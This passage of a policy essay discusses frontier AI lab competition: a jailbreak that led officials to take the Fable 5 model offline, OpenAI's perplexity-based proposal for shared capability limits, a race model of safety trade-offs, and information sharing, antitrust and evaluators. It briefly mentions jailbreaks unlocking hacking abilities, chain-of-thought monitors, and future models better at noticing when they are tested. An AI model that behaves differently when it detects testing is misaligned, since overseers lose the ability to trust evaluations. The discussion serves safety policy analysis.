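The argument about rivals' models had a practical test in June 2026, when the US government forced Fable 5 offline over the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Anthropic said in a statement that the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability and that defenders used it every day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials also told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems. According to WPXI, the security expert Alex Stamos also saw no added risk, and he included Chinese models in his comparison.

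If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, the argument works for what Amazon demonstrated. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so attackers knew about it and could easily switch to it. If it would do the task for any customer, Fable's refusal protected very few people. Defenders also make this kind of request, so blocking it hinders their work. The argument's main weakness is its evidence, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and outsiders could not check it.

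Officials could still reasonably worry about what else the jailbreak might unlock, because only Fable's safeguards kept the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 from the public. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave no help specific to Mythos. Independent testers could have checked this by trying the jailbreak on a range of exploit-building tasks and comparing the results with those of GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model.

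The newsletter *Alexa, Cancel the Future* observed that Anthropic's defence also worked against the company, because it implied that Fable was nothing special. But a model can be far ahead of its rivals even if a particular jailbreak unlocks only what they already offer. The defence also doesn't show that Fable was safe. If Fable with the jailbreak was as dangerous as GPT-5.5, officials could have treated the companies alike by restricting both models. The comparison is therefore a good objection to singling out Anthropic, but a much weaker objection to regulating models of this kind.

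The newsletter also relays a different account from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Sacks said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. If so, the dispute was partly about how much a fix would hurt users. A fix that stopped Fable from repairing code would have hurt many defenders and achieved little, so Anthropic had reason to resist it. The availability of GPT-5.5 would be a poor excuse for refusing a narrow fix that barely affected customers.

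Anthropic did not use the comparison to weaken its safeguards. When Fable returned, Anthropic said it was developing a shared standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If the standard's only baseline is what public models can currently do, the same jailbreak will seem less severe each time a rival releases a stronger model, even as hospitals face more danger. Two scores would be more useful. Officials could use a score relative to current public models to judge whether taking one product offline would help, and a score relative to the models of a fixed year to judge how dangerous the capability is.

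## Whether labs should tell one another how capable their models are

A lab that is willing to hold back if its rivals do needs to know how capable their models are, but labs rarely tell each other. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed some of this information about its own models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs use such measurements to agree on limits they would not yet cross. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually guard these figures as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

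### What perplexity measures

Labs first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain the base model is about text it has not seen. Suppose a test text has only three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

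perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is ln 4, or about 1.39, for this model and 0 for a perfect one. Lower is better on both scales.

OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code. The company doesn't state which logarithm it used, so the table's second column assumes a natural logarithm.

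| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model OpenAI doesn't name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
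| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Unknown |

On that assumption, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76. This improvement in prediction is modest for such a large change in ability. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

### The proposal for common limits

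Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and states what labs must achieve before exceeding it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Labs would then agree on further limits in the same way. He also wants shared norms for testing such models and for challenging each one's safety case by the time anyone first uses it.

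He thinks the matter is urgent because AI could rapidly improve pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring research could keep up. Between 0.68 and 0.70, he expects models to have new abilities that labs may not be testing for, and to be better at noticing when someone is testing them. A limit just above that range would stop labs before they found out what the abilities were.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't settle how labs would measure the milestone or who would verify it. Without a verifier, a lab that suspected a rival of crossing the limit could not check.

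Perplexity has one advantage over the computing thresholds in the American state laws and the EU AI Act. As labs learn to get more from the same computing power, a fixed number of operations allows stronger models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff in October that its base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he is right, a computing limit could have stopped OpenAI's model and allowed Microsoft's stronger one.

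### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. The first is that labs train on different data and use different test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose lab A's model has a log-perplexity of 1.0 with tokens that average four bytes, and lab B's has 1.2 with tokens that average five. B looks worse, but it predicts more text with each token. Converted to bits per byte, the scores are 0.36 for A and 0.35 for B, so B is slightly better. Suleyman has suggested that labs report bits per byte for this reason. They would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's internal code would be a poor choice, because its models may have learned from similar code.

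Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The maker of a browser couldn't tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can break into the browser. PYMNTS reports a related objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

For dual-use capabilities, the most serious weakness of perplexity is that it does not reflect most of what labs do after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. A lab could therefore stop at an agreed perplexity limit and still train its model to find and exploit software flaws. The "other measurements" Pachocki mentions would have to include direct tests of models' abilities in hacking and biology.

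Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Some of any text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, a smaller fall in perplexity will represent a larger gain in intelligence. Evenly spaced perplexity limits would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

The data may have problems too. According to Mowshowitz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but says OpenAI may also have distorted the graph by not correcting for a change in how it split text into tokens after GPT-4.

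### How other labs answered

Microsoft answered within days. With OpenAI's permission, it published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies divide text into tokens the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman also promised to share Microsoft's pretraining progress on a common test set.

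This was easier for Microsoft than it would be for others. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and Suleyman told staff in October that the company had already compared the models in private. Publishing the score probably gave away little that OpenAI didn't know.

By the end of November, Anthropic and Google had published no comparable scores. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December. Mowshowitz thinks a new technical figure could also expose the company to lawsuits from shareholders asking why it wasn't in the prospectus. The prospectus says that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, but Mowshowitz says it has not named a specific alternative to perplexity.

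Altman hopes talks about perplexity will help labs keep their promise of common standards under the White House Accord. So far, however, the only company to publish a score alongside OpenAI's already knew roughly how capable OpenAI's models were.

### Why sharing could support restraint

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. In the game with two labs and a penalty for releasing alone, each should hold back only if it thinks the other probably will. Published scores can make each lab somewhat more confident that the other is holding back. If OpenAI's score stays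 at 0.72 for six months, rivals that trust the score have a reason to believe OpenAI has stopped.

Shared scores would also make Anthropic's promises to delay more likely to take effect, because those promises depend on evidence about competitors. But some of that evidence has to be about competitors' safeguards, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Sharing would also help labs prepare for dangerous capabilities. A lab whose base model is approaching 0.76 now knows that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at that point, so it can test its own model for sudden gains before giving staff access.

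### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a less comfortable conclusion with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

score = capability − safety

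The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team gets 0 from a rival's success, the same as from a disaster.

Suppose two such teams, A and B, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1. If both know these numbers, B knows it can win if A is too careful. If A chose full safety, its score would be 0.5, and B could beat it with any safety level below 0.7. A would then reduce its safety, B would respond, and so on until B had no safety and A had 0.3. A would then win, with a 70% risk of disaster. If A had known only its own capability, it would have done best to choose a safety level of 0.75.

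Information can also reassure the leader. If B's capability were only 0.2 and A knew this, A could choose full safety and still win. But knowing the rival's capability makes this race more dangerous on average across all possible pairs of capabilities. The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for this race and for one with less enmity where capability matters less than taking risks.

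| What the two teams know | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how close the race is has little reason to cut corners. In the first row, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and the added danger if it wins cancels the benefit.

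That row hardly applies to labs today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI developers didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. But OpenAI now measures its progress regularly. Labs therefore choose between the second and third rows, where sharing raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one race and lowers it from 78% to 67% in the other. The model supports secrecy only when labs are hostile enough to each other, or when the technology depends more on skill than on taking risks.

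It also depends on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every team has the same enmity, and that all of them know exactly how the others will reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally. In a hacking disaster, the lab that made the AI model would probably suffer more than its rivals, which gives it an extra reason to be careful. Real labs also release many models and can punish each other for breaking a promise.

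Most importantly for Pachocki's proposal, the teams cannot commit themselves to a level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be safer than they otherwise would be in a race, and warn that secrecy can destroy the trust such an agreement needs. If an inspector could force every team to keep a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, whatever the teams knew about each other.

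Pachocki's limit would restrict capability instead of directly requiring safety. While the leading lab waits at the limit, the others would catch up, so all the labs would start again from about the same point once they reach the milestone. In the model, a leader with no lead cannot take any safety precautions without falling behind. A binding limit would therefore gain time but could make the next stage more dangerous, unless the agreement also required every lab to use the new monitoring tools afterwards. A limit that nobody enforced would be worse, since the labs would learn how close their rivals were and remain free to race.

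### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Labs already have a confidential channel for more specific warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive hacking, help with biological and other weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own.

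The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn from one another only for safety and security, such as improving tests or safeguards. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies share less if they fear penalties or losing ground to competitors. If the lab with the flaw-finding model were a member, it could warn the others that such a skill had appeared and explain how to test for it. They could use the warning to test their own models but not to train a competing product.

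Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used shared information to develop test material for dual-use prompts, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* that three members were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, which all of them profit from stopping. Outsiders can't tell whether members are as forthcoming about dangerous new capabilities, because the Forum's public accounts give no examples of members warning one another about them.

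Sharing is voluntary. As of May 2026, it took place only among the six members, though the Forum planned to include other frontier companies. Z.ai, which published the strongest open-weight hacking model of the summer, was not one of the six.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that tells others about a jailbreak runs little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause competition problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that talks about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development carry more legal risk, because they concern what companies will produce. A lab can slow down on its own, but an agreement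 between labs to slow down may look like a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

Officials and companies disagree about whether labs need an antitrust exemption. Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption just to talk about safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, since both could protect them from new competitors. Five days before Pachocki's proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

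Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages sharing that is probably legal. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact colleagues at rival labs about security problems because the law isn't clear enough. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and didn't open an inquiry into replacing them until February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that one lawsuit already alleges that leading developers coordinated to slow progress.

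A European case shows why regulators are wary of agreements between competitors. Carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A common AI limit would have the opposite purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in the same article that the law protects agreements to prevent catastrophes. But labs could still use a shared standard as an excuse to do no more than it requires. The agreement should set a minimum safety standard and leave every lab free to be more cautious.

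### Telling an evaluator instead

Labs could also give their scores to an outside evaluator, who would tell rivals only whether anyone had crossed the limit. Amodei has proposed giving organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lasting access to labs' internal systems, much like the access an employee has. METR has already produced a report on Anthropic, and the public version leaves out confidential material.

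| | Direct sharing | Reporting to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn | Each lab's score and the size of its lead | Whether every lab is below the limit |
| Comparing the scores | Each lab may use its own test | One secret test for every model |
| Checking for false reports | Rivals have to trust the lab | The evaluator can run the test itself |
| Competition law | Rivals exchange sensitive information | Less sensitive information reaches rivals, but an agreed limit may still restrain competition |
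| Main weakness | Can intensify a race | Depends on one body's access, honesty and security |

As long as every lab stays below the limit, the evaluator can reassure them all without revealing who is ahead. This avoids much of the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It works less well once a lab crosses the limit, because rivals learn from the announcement that somebody has a lead and may respond by racing. The labs would need to agree beforehand on what to do in that case. They could agree, for example, that the lab that crossed must stop training while the evaluator informs the government, and that the others will stay below the limit in the meantime.

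An evaluator that depends on labs for access or money may hesitate to accuse one of them. It can also miss a model that a lab trains out of its sight. If a developer outside the agreement publishes an open-weight model, the evaluator can score it only when it is too late to prevent the release.

Labs should therefore give precise scores to the evaluator rather than to rivals, who would mostly use them to judge how hard they have to race. But labs should send specific warnings directly to one another. If the lab with the flaw-finding model told only an evaluator, and the evaluator announced only that nobody had crossed the perplexity limit, a rival would have no reason to check whether its own model could break into a browser.
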